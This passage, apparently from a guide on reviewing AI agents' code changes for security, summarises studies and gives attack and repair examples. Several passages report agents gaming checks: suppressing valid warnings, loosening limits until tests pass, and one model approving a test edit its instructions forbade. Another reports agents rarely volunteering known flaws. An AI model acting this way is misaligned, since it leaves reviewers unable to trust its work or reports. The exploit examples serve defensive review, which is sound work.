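This function gives the right answers while the permission service works, but when the service is down, every user can see every invoice. The repair is to return `False` or let the exception through. Ordinary tests will pass with or without the repair, because only a test that deliberately makes the service fail will expose the difference. A reviewer cannot assume that the change includes such a test. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that half of the 4,387 agent pull requests that changed code under test did not add or change any tests.

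*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) measured how common such code is, using a static analyser of the same name, short for AI-Induced Risk Audit. The analyser has 15 checks for code that hides its own failures, and it leaves two of those checks to a human. In a pilot, Parris ran it on 300 files from AI agents' pull requests and 300 from projects last changed before 2022. It reported 61 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 43 in the human ones.

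The pilot's results for TypeScript were unstable. Across all checks, the human files had 32 high-severity findings and the AI files had 15, but 22 of the 32 came from a single file. Without that file, the human total drops to ten, fewer than the AI total.

Parris then repeated the comparison with 955 files per group, matched by language and size, with no more than four human files from any project. The AI files had 263 exception-handling failures and the human files had 185, a ratio of 1.4, as in the pilot. Across all checks, AI files had more high-severity findings in each of the three languages. Human files did worse on some checks, including one for unsupervised background tasks.

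Parris built the tool and proposed the theory it was meant to test, that training rewards models for code that appears to succeed. He also warns that some of the flagged handlers may be intentional. The groups could differ in ways that the matching did not cover. A web service, for example, needs more exception handling than a charting library. The study also doesn't show that any of these handlers were written in response to an error. An agent may write one in its first draft, before there are any errors for it to silence.

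The search is worth doing in human-written code too. On these figures, a reviewer would get about one such finding for every five human-written files and slightly more than one for every four AI-written files.

### Type escapes

TypeScript's `any` turns off type checking for a value. It matters for security mainly when the value comes from outside, as in this login code:

```ts
const token = req.body.token as any
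const user = await users.findOne({ token })
```

The programmer expects text, but an attacker can send the object `{"$ne": null}`. The MongoDB database treats this as "anything except null", so the query finds a user even though the attacker has no valid token. If the incoming value had been declared as `unknown`, the compiler would have reported an error until the code checked that it was text. The code would also have compiled with the value declared as `string` and no check, but the vulnerability would have remained.

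Human programmers also use `any` often. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type?*, counted 79,735 uses in 305 TypeScript applications, or about one per 100 lines in the average application. Applications that used `any` more had slightly more signs of poor code quality, but bug fixes did not make up a significantly larger share of their changes.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types. Agents added an average of 2.16 uses of `any` per pull request and people added 0.24, a ninefold difference. That figure overstates the contrast if the agents' pull requests were also larger, and the study reports no adjustment for size. If they were four times as large, the difference per line would be only about twofold. The effect size was also small, which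 suggests that the pull requests varied widely within each group. Agents differed from one another too, and Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added. The study uses data downloaded in October 2025, so it covers only older agents.

Lee and colleagues also found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones. But projects had rejected only 2.6% of the human pull requests, so most of those were evidently still undecided. The difference in acceptance rates is therefore weak evidence that reviewers were lenient about the agents' type escapes.

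A reviewer can test whether a type edit repaired anything by comparing the JavaScript that the TypeScript compiles to before and after the edit. JavaScript has no type annotations, so an edit that changes only types leaves the compiled code as it was. If the type error pointed to a real bug and the JavaScript is unchanged, the bug is still there. The tool in *AgenticTyper* (2026) makes the same comparison after every edit, but to make sure that adding types to an old program doesn't change what it does.

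### Permissions that grew

Cloud providers usually name the action they refused. A program that cannot read a theme's logo from Amazon's storage service might get an error saying that it is not authorised to perform `s3:GetObject`. Here is a quick way to end the error, followed by the proper repair:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::themes/*" }
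```

The first rule also lets the program, and anyone who takes it over, read, overwrite and delete every other file the company keeps there.

Rules like these are part of *infrastructure as code*, the files that describe a company's servers, networks and access rights. For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) used language models to classify 231,151 pull requests to such files and checked samples by hand. Of the AI agents' pull requests that extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions.

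This figure is not alarming in context, because extending infrastructure means adding resources, and a new resource often needs new permissions. Barrak and colleagues report no human figure for extensions. Across all kinds of changes, 9.8% of human pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% of those that an agent had openly submitted or signed and 14.2% of those in which only the individual commits revealed an agent. The researchers could not establish that either agent group differed from humans. They also did not record whether a permission error had come first, or whether the new permission was wider than necessary. The results are therefore a reason to read permission changes closely, especially in extensions, whether a human or an agent wrote them.

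Agents took another shortcut, writing passwords or keys into the code, less often than people did. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found this in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

### Tests that stopped failing

Suppose that a shop's program subtracts the tax instead of adding it, and that a test expects a price of 100 with a tax of 20 to come to 120. The program returns 80 and the test fails. Any of these edits to the test would make it pass:

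```python
assert total == 80
assert total > 0
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
```

The reviewer should compare a test's new expected value with the requirement. A match with the program's output doesn't show that the value is correct, because whoever edited the test may have copied it from that output.

Agents do not seem to delete tests more often than people do, though users have complained about agents that skip failing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, pull requests written with an agent's help were more likely to add tests than purely human ones. The odds that they modified existing tests were 24% to 30% lower, and the odds that they deleted any were 23% to 49% lower. When they did modify tests, they more often added assertions.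 The study covers only merged changes, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst cases. It also did not count skipped tests or judge whether modified assertions had become weaker.

A small edit can get past a reviewer who would refuse a large one. In a simulated software release in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a colleague asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a failing test for a word game. Claude refused because this would have left the game's checker with no tests. The colleague then proposed commenting out only the failing line, and Claude approved this as "a lot narrower than disabling the test", although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. Little was at stake, since the line itself was faulty and no player would have been harmed. But the colleague only needed to disable the one line that had exposed a problem, and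 the narrower edit did that.

A code change can make a test out of date without making it fail. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 314 changes to Java programs and asked them to update the tests. One change altered how a library laid out its text, but an existing test still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the results. Agents were worst at finding such tests, scoring about 36% on a measure that combines the share of affected tests they found with the share of their picks that were right. They mostly ran the tests and repaired those that failed, so they often missed outdated tests that still passed. When a change alters behaviour on purpose, a reviewer should therefore also check the unedited tests for that behaviour.

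Edits to the build need the closest reading because they can weaken every check at once. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 43.1% to 56.2% of agents' pull requests that changed both program code and deployment files were merged without human inspection. If such a change also edits the file that defines the automated checks, a pass means only that the code passed the edited checks. The reviewer can run the previous version of that file on the new code to see whether it still passes.

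### When a repair tool counts a vanished warning as fixed

Suppression comments make a linter or scanner ignore a line, and some tools then leave no sign of the warning. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) gives the example of ai-deep-sast, a Cisco tool that runs the scanner Semgrep. The tool flags `return eval(data)`, which runs incoming text as code, but if the line ends with the comment `# nosemgrep`, the report omits both the line and the suppression. A reviewer can see what these comments were hiding by running Semgrep once with `--disable-nosem`, which makes it ignore them.

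Agents now deal with warnings in bulk, so it matters how they decide that a warning is fixed. The simplest test is whether it has disappeared. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, found that earlier repair tools often checked little more than that. Their own agent first decides whether a warning is real. It repairs the code if so, and otherwise adds a suppression. It then accepts an edit only after three steps:

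1. The project builds.
2. The static analyser no longer reports the warning and reports no new ones.
3. The project's tests pass.

If a step fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Joos and colleagues ran it on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, then measured what happened with fewer steps:

| Steps in use | Edits let through that all three steps together would have rejected |
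|---|---|
| Build and static analyser | 9 |
| Build only | 123 |
| None | 249 |

Rerunning the analyser caught far more bad edits than the tests did. But in this table, an edit counts as correct if it passes all three steps, so the table cannot include mistakes that all three miss.

A comment that wrongly suppresses a warning does not affect how the program runs, so the build still works, the warning disappears and the tests give the same results as before. The agent suppressed 304 warnings, and its own three checks accepted all but one of these edits. The researchers inspected 100 of the suppressions by hand and found that 19 had silenced a valid warning. Since only one edit was rejected, at least 18 of those 19 must have passed all three checks. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model by now. A newer one would probably misjudge fewer warnings, but the checks would still not catch the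 ones it did misjudge.

The scope of a suppression also matters. In Java, the comment `//NOSONAR` silences every warning on one line, while the annotation `@SuppressWarnings` can silence a rule for a whole class, including code added later. For this reason, Joos and colleagues told their agent to prefer the comment.

Even a real repair can be loosened to make the tests pass. One warning concerned a program that unpacked archives without any limit, which left it open to a *zip bomb*, a small archive that expands to an enormous size. The agent added limits on the size and the compression ratio. Two tests then failed because their archives exceeded the permitted ratio, so the agent raised that limit until they passed. The program is probably safer than before, but the tests showed only that the limit was high enough for legitimate archives. None of the three steps checked whether it was low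 enough to stop a zip bomb.

### The certificate error in the archive service

Some of the warnings in that study were for code that didn't verify a server's hostname. A comment suppressing such a warning would pass all three steps, much as `verify=False` passed the archive service's functional test.

The proper repair leaves validation on and tells the test run to trust the test server:

```diff
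-    response = requests.get(url, timeout=30, verify=False)
+    response = requests.get(url, timeout=30)
```

```sh
REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE=tests/test-server.pem pytest
```

The file `test-server.pem` contains the test server's certificate. The `requests` library reads the environment variable `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` and accepts that certificate for this run only. The program itself contains no special case that somebody could forget to remove before release.

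The functional test passes with either version of the line, so it cannot show whether the repair is in place. A negative test can:

```python
def test_refuses_untrusted_certificate(untrusted_server, tmp_path):
    with pytest.raises(requests.exceptions.SSLError):
        fetch_and_unpack(untrusted_server.url, str(tmp_path))
    assert list(tmp_path.iterdir()) == []
```

Here `untrusted_server` is a small local server that offers a harmless archive and whose self-signed certificate is not in the file. With `verify=False`, the function downloads and unpacks the archive without raising an exception, so the test fails. With the repaired line, `requests` raises an error before downloading anything, so the test passes. The reviewer should put `verify=False` back once to confirm that the test fails.

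The negative test also catches a common compromise, `verify=not TESTING`, because running the test turns validation off. That line would protect customers only as long as nobody set `TESTING` on the live server.

A further test should connect to the trusted test server under a name that its certificate does not list. In `requests`, one setting controls both the certificate check and the name check. Other libraries control them separately, and PayPal's programmers repaired only one of the two checks.

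## Reviewing a change for defences nobody asked for

The archive service now validates certificates, but it still accepts hostile file names and internal addresses. To find missing defences like these, a reviewer should work out what the change lets an outsider do before reading the code.

### What the change lets an outsider do

The reviewer lists the inputs an outsider controls, what those inputs can reach, and what the outsider may do with each. In the archive service, the outsider is either the customer who pastes the link or the owner of the server it leads to:

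| Input the outsider controls | What it can reach | What the outsider may do |
|---|---|---|
| The web address | Any machine the service can contact | Name a public website |
| The server's reply, including a redirect to another address | The same machines | Redirect to another public website at most |
| The names and types of the archive's entries | Any file the service can write | Fill the customer's own theme folder |
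| The size of the archive | The server's memory and disk | Use as much as a theme needs |

Only the first of these inputs appears in the function's signature. The others come from a server that the customer may own. The table omits the function's second argument, `target`, because the application is supposed to choose that folder. The reviewer has to confirm this in the calling code, since a customer who could choose the folder could overwrite another customer's theme.

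The last column is a matter of policy, which is seldom written in the code. In the LocalAI task described earlier, every agent let users read any file on the server. The agents did handle symbolic links, which are entries that point to a file elsewhere. As Wu and colleagues point out, this established where a file was, but not whether a user was allowed to read it. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its code with its own files, but all of them were inside the permitted folder. A reviewer may have to ask whoever is responsible for the product what the policy is.

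### Which questions to ask first

The list leads to seven questions. They are roughly in order, starting with the defences that models most rarely added unasked in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, so a reviewer who runs out of time will at least have covered the most likely omissions.

| Question | Example of a missing defence | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Which data may leave? | A published report contains a password | Set the password to a unique word and search every report for it |
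| Which destinations may the program contact? | A customer's link leads to an internal machine | Link to an internal server that records its visitors, and check that nobody came |
| Who may act? | A customer opens someone else's invoice by changing a number in the address | Log in as one customer and request another's invoice |
| Which inputs must the program refuse? | A tiny archive expands until the disk is full | Send an archive just over the limit |
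| What can the input turn into? | A settings file creates an object, or a folder name runs as a command | Send input that would create a marker file, and check that the file does not exist |
| Which paths can the input name? | An archive entry leads out of its folder | Unpack such an entry and look for the file outside |
| Can the input make the program leave its own memory? | A malformed image makes a library read past the end of a list | Open the image with a memory checker running |

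### From an answer to a negative test

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* builds each security test from an attacker-controlled input, the operation that input reaches and a harmful effect the test can detect. An agent writes the test before the code exists and never sees the code, so the code's assumptions cannot carry over into the test. Reviewers can get some of this benefit by writing their tests before they read the change closely.

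Suppose that customers may see only their own invoices. The attacker controls the invoice number, the operation is a database lookup, and the harm is another customer's address on the page:

```python
def test_only_the_owner_sees_an_invoice(client, alice, bob, bobs_invoice):
    page = f"/invoices/{bobs_invoice.id}"
    assert bobs_invoice.address in client.get(page, user=bob).text
    assert bobs_invoice.address not in client.get(page, user=alice).text
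```

The first assertion is needed because a page that showed nothing to anyone would pass the second. *SecProbe* (2026), which generates security tasks for coding agents, likewise requires tests that distinguish a real defence from a broken feature.

The test checks for the address itself because an error message is poor evidence that no harm occurred. Wu and colleagues found that a file-deletion test in SALLM, an older benchmark, checked for the expected error message but not whether the protected file still existed. Their own security tests had to attack through the same entry point as the functional tests. A test that could not run had to count as a failure, because a skipped security test is easily mistaken for one that passed.

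The reviewer should also run each test with and without the defence. If a test passes without it, either the code has another defence that the reviewer overlooked or the test never reaches the dangerous operation. *AuraForge* (2026), a system that generates security tests, keeps only those that fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. It treats this as a minimum, because one vulnerable version and one repaired version cannot show how well the test would work on other programs.

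### Two repairs that pass their tests and still fail

In the archive service, the question about destinations exposes the internal-address fault, and the question about paths exposes the archive-path fault. Here is a negative test for each:

```python
def test_archive_stays_in_its_folder(test_server, tmp_path):
    target = tmp_path / "theme"
    target.mkdir()
    url = test_server.publish({"../settings.py": b"DEBUG = True"})
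    with pytest.raises((ValueError, tarfile.FilterError)):
        fetch_and_unpack(url, str(target))
    assert not (tmp_path / "settings.py").exists()

def test_refuses_internal_address(internal_server, tmp_path):
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        fetch_and_unpack(internal_server.url, str(tmp_path))
    assert internal_server.requests == []
```

Here `test_server` is the team's own server, which has a public address and a certificate that the test run trusts. `internal_server` runs on the testing machine, serves a harmless archive and records every request. Both tests fail on the current code, which downloads and unpacks both archives without raising an error.

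A programmer or an agent might respond with two checks:

```python
def require_public(url):
    host = urlsplit(url).hostname
    for result in socket.getaddrinfo(host, None):
        if not ipaddress.ip_address(result[4][0]).is_global:
            raise PermissionError("not a public address")

def require_safe_names(archive):
    for name in archive.getnames():
        if name.startswith("/") or ".." in name.split("/"):
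            raise ValueError("path leads outside the folder")
```

The service calls the first check before downloading the archive and the second before unpacking it. Both tests now pass, but an attacker can bypass both checks.

A customer can get past `require_public` by linking to their own public server and having it redirect to `http://10.0.0.5/admin`. The `requests` library follows redirects by default, and nothing checks the new address. An attacker who controls a domain name can also do this without a redirect, by making the name resolve to a public address during the check and an internal one during the download.

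To get past `require_safe_names`, the attacker puts two entries in the archive:

```text
assets                symbolic link to /srv/app
assets/settings.py    ordinary file
```

Neither name begins with a slash or contains `..`. Python 3.11 creates the link, then follows it and writes the second entry to `/srv/app/settings.py`.

A better repair acts at the point where the harm would happen. With `extractall(target, filter="data")`, Python checks each entry, including links, as it unpacks it. Python has to be up to date because some archives could get past this filter in older versions. For the addresses, `allow_redirects=False` stops the redirect, though some legitimate links will also stop working. A network rule that stops the service from reaching internal machines also blocks the domain name trick. Each attack should have its own test. For example, `test_server` can send a redirect to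 `internal_server`, which should record no request.

The address check also breaks the certificate test from the previous section. That test's server runs on the testing machine, so the service now refuses its address before it checks the certificate. The test fails because it requires an `SSLError`, so the team knows to move the untrusted certificate to a public test server. If the test had accepted any exception, it would still pass but would no longer test the certificate.

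Incomplete repairs like these are common in real software. *Artemis* (2025) lists four causes of published server-side request forgery flaws in PHP applications. In two of them, the program checked the address but attackers could bypass the check. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a guard against internal addresses that let through `::ffff:127.0.0.1`, another way to write the local machine's address. An attack on a running server revealed the gap. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites PyYAML, a library for reading settings files, where the first repair of one flaw still let attackers run code.

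Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, measured how often code passes its negative tests but fails against other attacks. They gave five models 31 short Python tasks. Each task had some tests that the model could use and others that were hidden from it, which covered different kinds of attack and behaviour. Of the programs that passed every visible test, between 5.6% and 18.8% failed a hidden one. One such program checked web addresses but mishandled encoded separators and user names placed before the host name.

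The rate was lowest (5.6%) for models that had seen only the written requirement, and highest for models that had read the visible tests before writing the code. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because 389 programs passed the visible tests in the second group, compared with 213 in the first. Even so, it seems wise to keep a few negative tests where the agent cannot read them.

### The code that the agent imitated

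The agents that exposed syft's signing password had labelled it the same way as the fields around it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested how far agents repeat a project's existing vulnerabilities. They gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, three agents each had to build 96 small web applications. Each application went into a folder beside up to five finished ones that it did not depend on. These neighbours were all secure, all insecure or absent. Compared with no neighbours, insecure ones lowered the share of applications that were both functional and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4, so agents copy good examples as well as bad ones.

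The second experiment used 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where the original code had contained a memory flaw. Five agents had to fill in the missing code, and similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary check or lacked it. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, GPT-5.6-Sol read a similar function in another file and included the bounds check when that function had one, but left it out otherwise.

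Across all 20 places, 91% of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts built and withstood the known attack when the similar code was secure, compared with 42% when it was insecure. The average gap for the five agents was 35.4 points, much larger than the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours in the first experiment. The difference is probably because these agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task.

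The researchers chose only places with similar code nearby, so the 35-point gap applies only to such places. They also did not test these tasks without examples, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from bad examples doing harm and how much from good ones helping. In the web applications, insecure neighbours made little difference if the new application could not have the same kinds of flaws.

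Instructions changed the size of the gap but did not close it. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request, widened it to between 39 and 55 points in the C and C++ projects. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general request for security, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code.

The agents could often identify the flaws in their code when asked, but they rarely warned about them unprompted. When the researchers asked three agents whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar insecure code in 76.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 volunteered a warning most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five agents never did.

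A reviewer therefore has to read the code that the agent imitated as well as the change. The reviewer can check the agent's log for the files it opened. Without a log, the reviewer can ask the agent why it wrote the code that way, or search the project for similar functions. The agent's explanation may be wrong, but it usually leads to code worth reading. Matching the older code is a good reason for a style choice, but it doesn't justify leaving out a defence. If the older code lacks the defence too, the project has two vulnerabilities, and the team should repair both so that the next agent does not copy the one that remains.

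### Auditing until the report is empty

Another way to look for missing defences is to have agents audit the code repeatedly. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, did this with ten Linux utilities, from about 400 to nearly 20,000 lines long, that Claude Code had written from their manuals. An agent with no memory of the earlier work audited each program for security, and another agent fixed the problems it reported. A further audit then checked whether the program still did what its manual said. The cycle ended when a security report contained nothing of high or medium severity, or after 20 rounds.

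The smallest programs needed one or two rounds, and `make`, which builds software, needed fourteen. In `less`, which displays text files, the auditors found reads outside the program's memory and more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory. In `tnftp`, which transfers files, an auditor noticed that a malicious server could send control codes to the user's terminal. The manual did not require protection against this, so this audit did find a missing defence.

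A single round often missed part of a problem. One round on `less` repaired a place where the program failed to close a file, the next found three more, and a later round found the last. When reviewers find one missing defence, they should search for every other place that needs it. Repairs sometimes broke things that had worked. They can also add vulnerabilities, so the reviewer should ask the questions again about the repaired code. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 41 cases in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability that was not in the code it started from.

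Shafique and colleagues then fed the finished programs large amounts of random input. The ten AI-written programs had five distinct crashes or hangs, compared with 19 in the human-written originals, and three of the five came from existing libraries. This is a good result for the process as a whole, but without unaudited versions for comparison, nobody can tell how much the security audits contributed. Random input also reveals only crashes and hangs, so it would not expose a program that showed one customer's invoice to another.

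Stopping when an auditor's report is empty partly repeats the habit of stopping when the last error disappears. It is a better place to stop, because an auditor looks for faults that cause no error. But an empty report may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong place. In the same study, `make` passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of checks against its manual while it could still build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build real software with it.

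A second audit of the same code may also give a different report. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that ten runs of an identical scan produced 243 different findings in total. Only 56 of these appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. On average, a second run added 32 findings and a third added 18. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Tal, Kloos and colleagues at Snyk examined 161 findings that models reported and Snyk's own scanner did not. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs. Many one-off findings may be false alarms, but a reviewer cannot know that without checking them.

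More runs do not help if the auditor never looks at the faulty code. *The History Is the Detector* also tested an old version of Pillow, an image library, in which people later found 21 vulnerabilities. The first stage of the scan passed only five of these on to the model that judges them, so rerunning the model could not have found the other 16.

The list of questions gives a better stopping point. The reviewer can stop when every question that applies has an answer, some line of code or setting enforces that answer, and a negative test fails without that code or setting. This will not catch an attack that nobody thought of, but unlike an empty report, it shows which questions remain open.

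### Which changes are worth this much work

Few teams can do this for every change. The experts who reviewed the tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark took 20 to 45 minutes per program, and they already knew what the flaw was. At half an hour per change, a team that merges 30 changes a day would need 15 hours of review daily.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs a second pass, as the code that exposed syft's password was only nine lines long. A better test is whether the change would alter the table of what an outsider can do, by accepting a new input from outside, letting an existing input reach new data or a new destination, or changing who may do something. If it does none of these, for example because it only sorts a list of names differently, the reviewer can skip the second pass. Changes to shared functions need a little more care, because a function that was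 safe with employees' input may now have a caller that passes it customers' input.

The remaining changes still differ in risk. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes a security manual that grades applications by their exposure, the sensitivity of their data and the damage a failure would do. The same three criteria can rank changes. The archive service should get all seven questions because any customer can use it, it writes files and it sits inside the company's network. The first three questions are probably enough for an internal tool that five employees use to plan lunches.

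Teams can also save work by giving the agent the answers before it writes the code. For 59 short Python tasks, Farinha gave an agent security requirements selected from the manual, which is his own. The share of tasks where the code passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, but the number where it passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The share that passed both rose from 20% to 31%, though that rise could be chance. In a second experiment, part of the functional loss came from code that was stricter than the task required. For example, one application rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Requirements should therefore be as specific as the answers in the reviewer's list. "Only public addresses, and no redirects" leaves an agent less to guess than "validate all input".

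## Dividing the review between people, scanners and models

A team that cannot ask all seven questions about every change has to leave much of the review to colleagues, static analysers and other models. Each finds flaws that the others miss, but some flaws get past all three.

### What people find

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most had at least three years' professional experience, and nobody told them the experiment was about security. One version of the change contained a textbook SQL injection. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Of the 80 reviewers given the injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the unchecked number.

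Both flaws come from failing to validate input, and a similar check would fix either. But reviewers had seen SQL injection before, while they had to work out for themselves how to exploit the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the injection and another seven found the unchecked number, but 45 of the 66 reviewers looking for the unchecked number never found it. Some of those 45 mistook an ordinary bug, planted as a control, for the vulnerability.

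Reviewers at work don't get a warning like that, but somebody can ask them to look for security problems. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested such a request on 150 reviewers, using a code change with two flaws. An error message wrote sensitive data to a log, and the program hashed passwords with the outdated MD5.

| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the leak into the log | Found the MD5 hash |
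|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a short checklist that covered both flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws multiplied their odds of finding one by about eight. The only person who found the leak without being asked worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. One reviewer who missed the MD5 hash had assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Like the students and freelancers who stored passwords, many of these reviewers could do the security work but did not see it as part of the task.

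The checklists made no significant difference, even the one written for these two flaws, so the seven questions in the previous section may not help either. Each of those questions leads to a negative test, whereas the participants only had to mark every checklist item "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The experiment did not include this more demanding approach, so whether it works better is unknown.

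These participants were volunteers who finished an online task, and more than two thirds of the people who opened it did not finish it. Paid reviewers have also missed vulnerabilities. In an experiment published in 2013, none of 30 developers hired to review the whole of a small web application found all seven known vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and people who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

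There is less evidence about people who check AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) covers 14 coding sessions in which developers used AI assistants, and only two participants caught a security problem that nobody had mentioned. One saw that the code took the user's identity from the request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were more security concerns, and it named one. People may also trust a model's security advice too much. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues had ChatGPT recommend MD5 to 76 people, and warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on it.

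### Who reviews agents' pull requests

For *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of agents' and people's pull requests in open-source projects that had received both:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those, reviewed by agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
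| Of those, reviewed by people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those, reviewed by both | 34.3% | 21.9% |

The 71% figure applies only to these projects. In the larger set they came from, 39% of the 33,596 pull requests by agents had a recorded review.

The 8.1% understates how often people reviewed agents' code, because it leaves out the mixed reviews, in which they also took part. Altogether, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Their comments differed in kind, however. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a linter error, compared with under 2% on human ones.

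More people may have read these changes than the records show. If a maintainer read a change carefully but merged it without commenting, Duma and colleagues had to class it as unreviewed because there was no comment to count. They counted a comment that said only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. The number of comments therefore doesn't show whether a change was reviewed well, and it is better to look for a question about security and an answer to it.

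A reviewer who knows the project can point out relevant code outside the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 comments that people had left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named such code. In one case, the reviewer pointed out that the project already had a more suitable function. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed many such references. Perhaps few of these comments were about security, but a missing defence can often be fixed the same way, by using a function the project already has, such as one that checks file paths.

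### What a static analyser can match

A static analyser's simplest rules match text such as `verify=False`, and more elaborate ones follow a value from a web request to a database query. The analyser applies its rules to every line of every change, which no person will do. It is well suited to finding silenced checks because most of them leave recognisable text. It can find a missing defence only if the surrounding code has a recognisable form.

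Khan's (2026) master's thesis, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, compared two analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, with manual attacks. Three models wrote 75 small web services, and the analysers raised alerts in 61 of them. About a third of the alerts were false. The most common genuine finding was a password or key written into the code.

Khan then attacked 30 of the services by hand and found flaws in 22. He had chosen the 30 for their unusually good or bad results in the automated tests, so this is not a failure rate for all 75. The more interesting result is what the analysers had missed. Here is one such flaw, slightly shortened:

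```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    role: str

class UserCreate(UserBase):
    password: str
```

The public registration page accepts a `UserCreate`, which inherits the field `role`. Anyone who adds `"role": "admin"` to the request becomes an administrator. The types are correct and the code calls no dangerous function, so an ordinary scanner rule has nothing to match. Other services crashed on a huge request before checking the sender's key, or charged twice for one order if two payments arrived together. One sent requests to any address a user gave it, including that of its own database.

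Khan also used a tool that attacks a running program automatically. It found many crashes, but in the task about user roles it could not log in, because only an existing administrator could create an account. So it tested nothing behind the login, where most of the permission rules were. In 2011, Finifter compared this kind of black-box testing with manual review of web applications and found that manual review was more effective overall, but that each method did better on different types of vulnerability.

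Adding more analysers does not help much if they all work in a similar way. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, ran six tools on code with 90 flaws that their own product had proved mathematically. The six tools together caught two. Many of the rest were integer overflows in lines like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If `n` is 2^30 + 1 and each integer takes four bytes, the product is 2^32 + 4. A 32-bit number can't hold that and keeps only the 4, so the program reserves space for one integer and then writes about a billion integers.

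The founders of the company selling the product ran this comparison, and their proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On an ordinary 64-bit computer the multiplication would not overflow, so some of the "proven" flaws may not exist there, and an analyser would be right to ignore those. The comparison is stronger evidence that similar tools miss the same flaws than it is that analysers miss 98% of real vulnerabilities.

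### Models that review code

A model can open other files and infer what a function is for and how an attacker would use it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested this at Airbnb in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, using the company's past vulnerabilities, which outsiders, hired testers or its engineers had reported. In 40 cases, a model reviewed the pull request that introduced the vulnerability, and in 49 it searched the whole repository as it stood just before the fix. A second model judged whether the first model's findings would have dealt with the known vulnerability.

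GPT-5.5 did best on the pull requests, finding 57% of the vulnerabilities, and Sonnet 4.6 did best on the repositories, with 69%. With so few cases, the true rates could be about 15 points higher or lower. The researchers had also improved the instructions by studying failures, and they suspected that the instructions now fit these cases too closely. The two providers' models had different strengths. One provider's were better at turning an oddity in the code into a workable attack, while the other's read more files and searched for known patterns.

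These are good results, because all of these vulnerabilities had reached production despite whatever review the code had received. They are not comparable with the 46% and 61% that people achieved in the 2022 experiment, where the flaws were simpler and the change was short.

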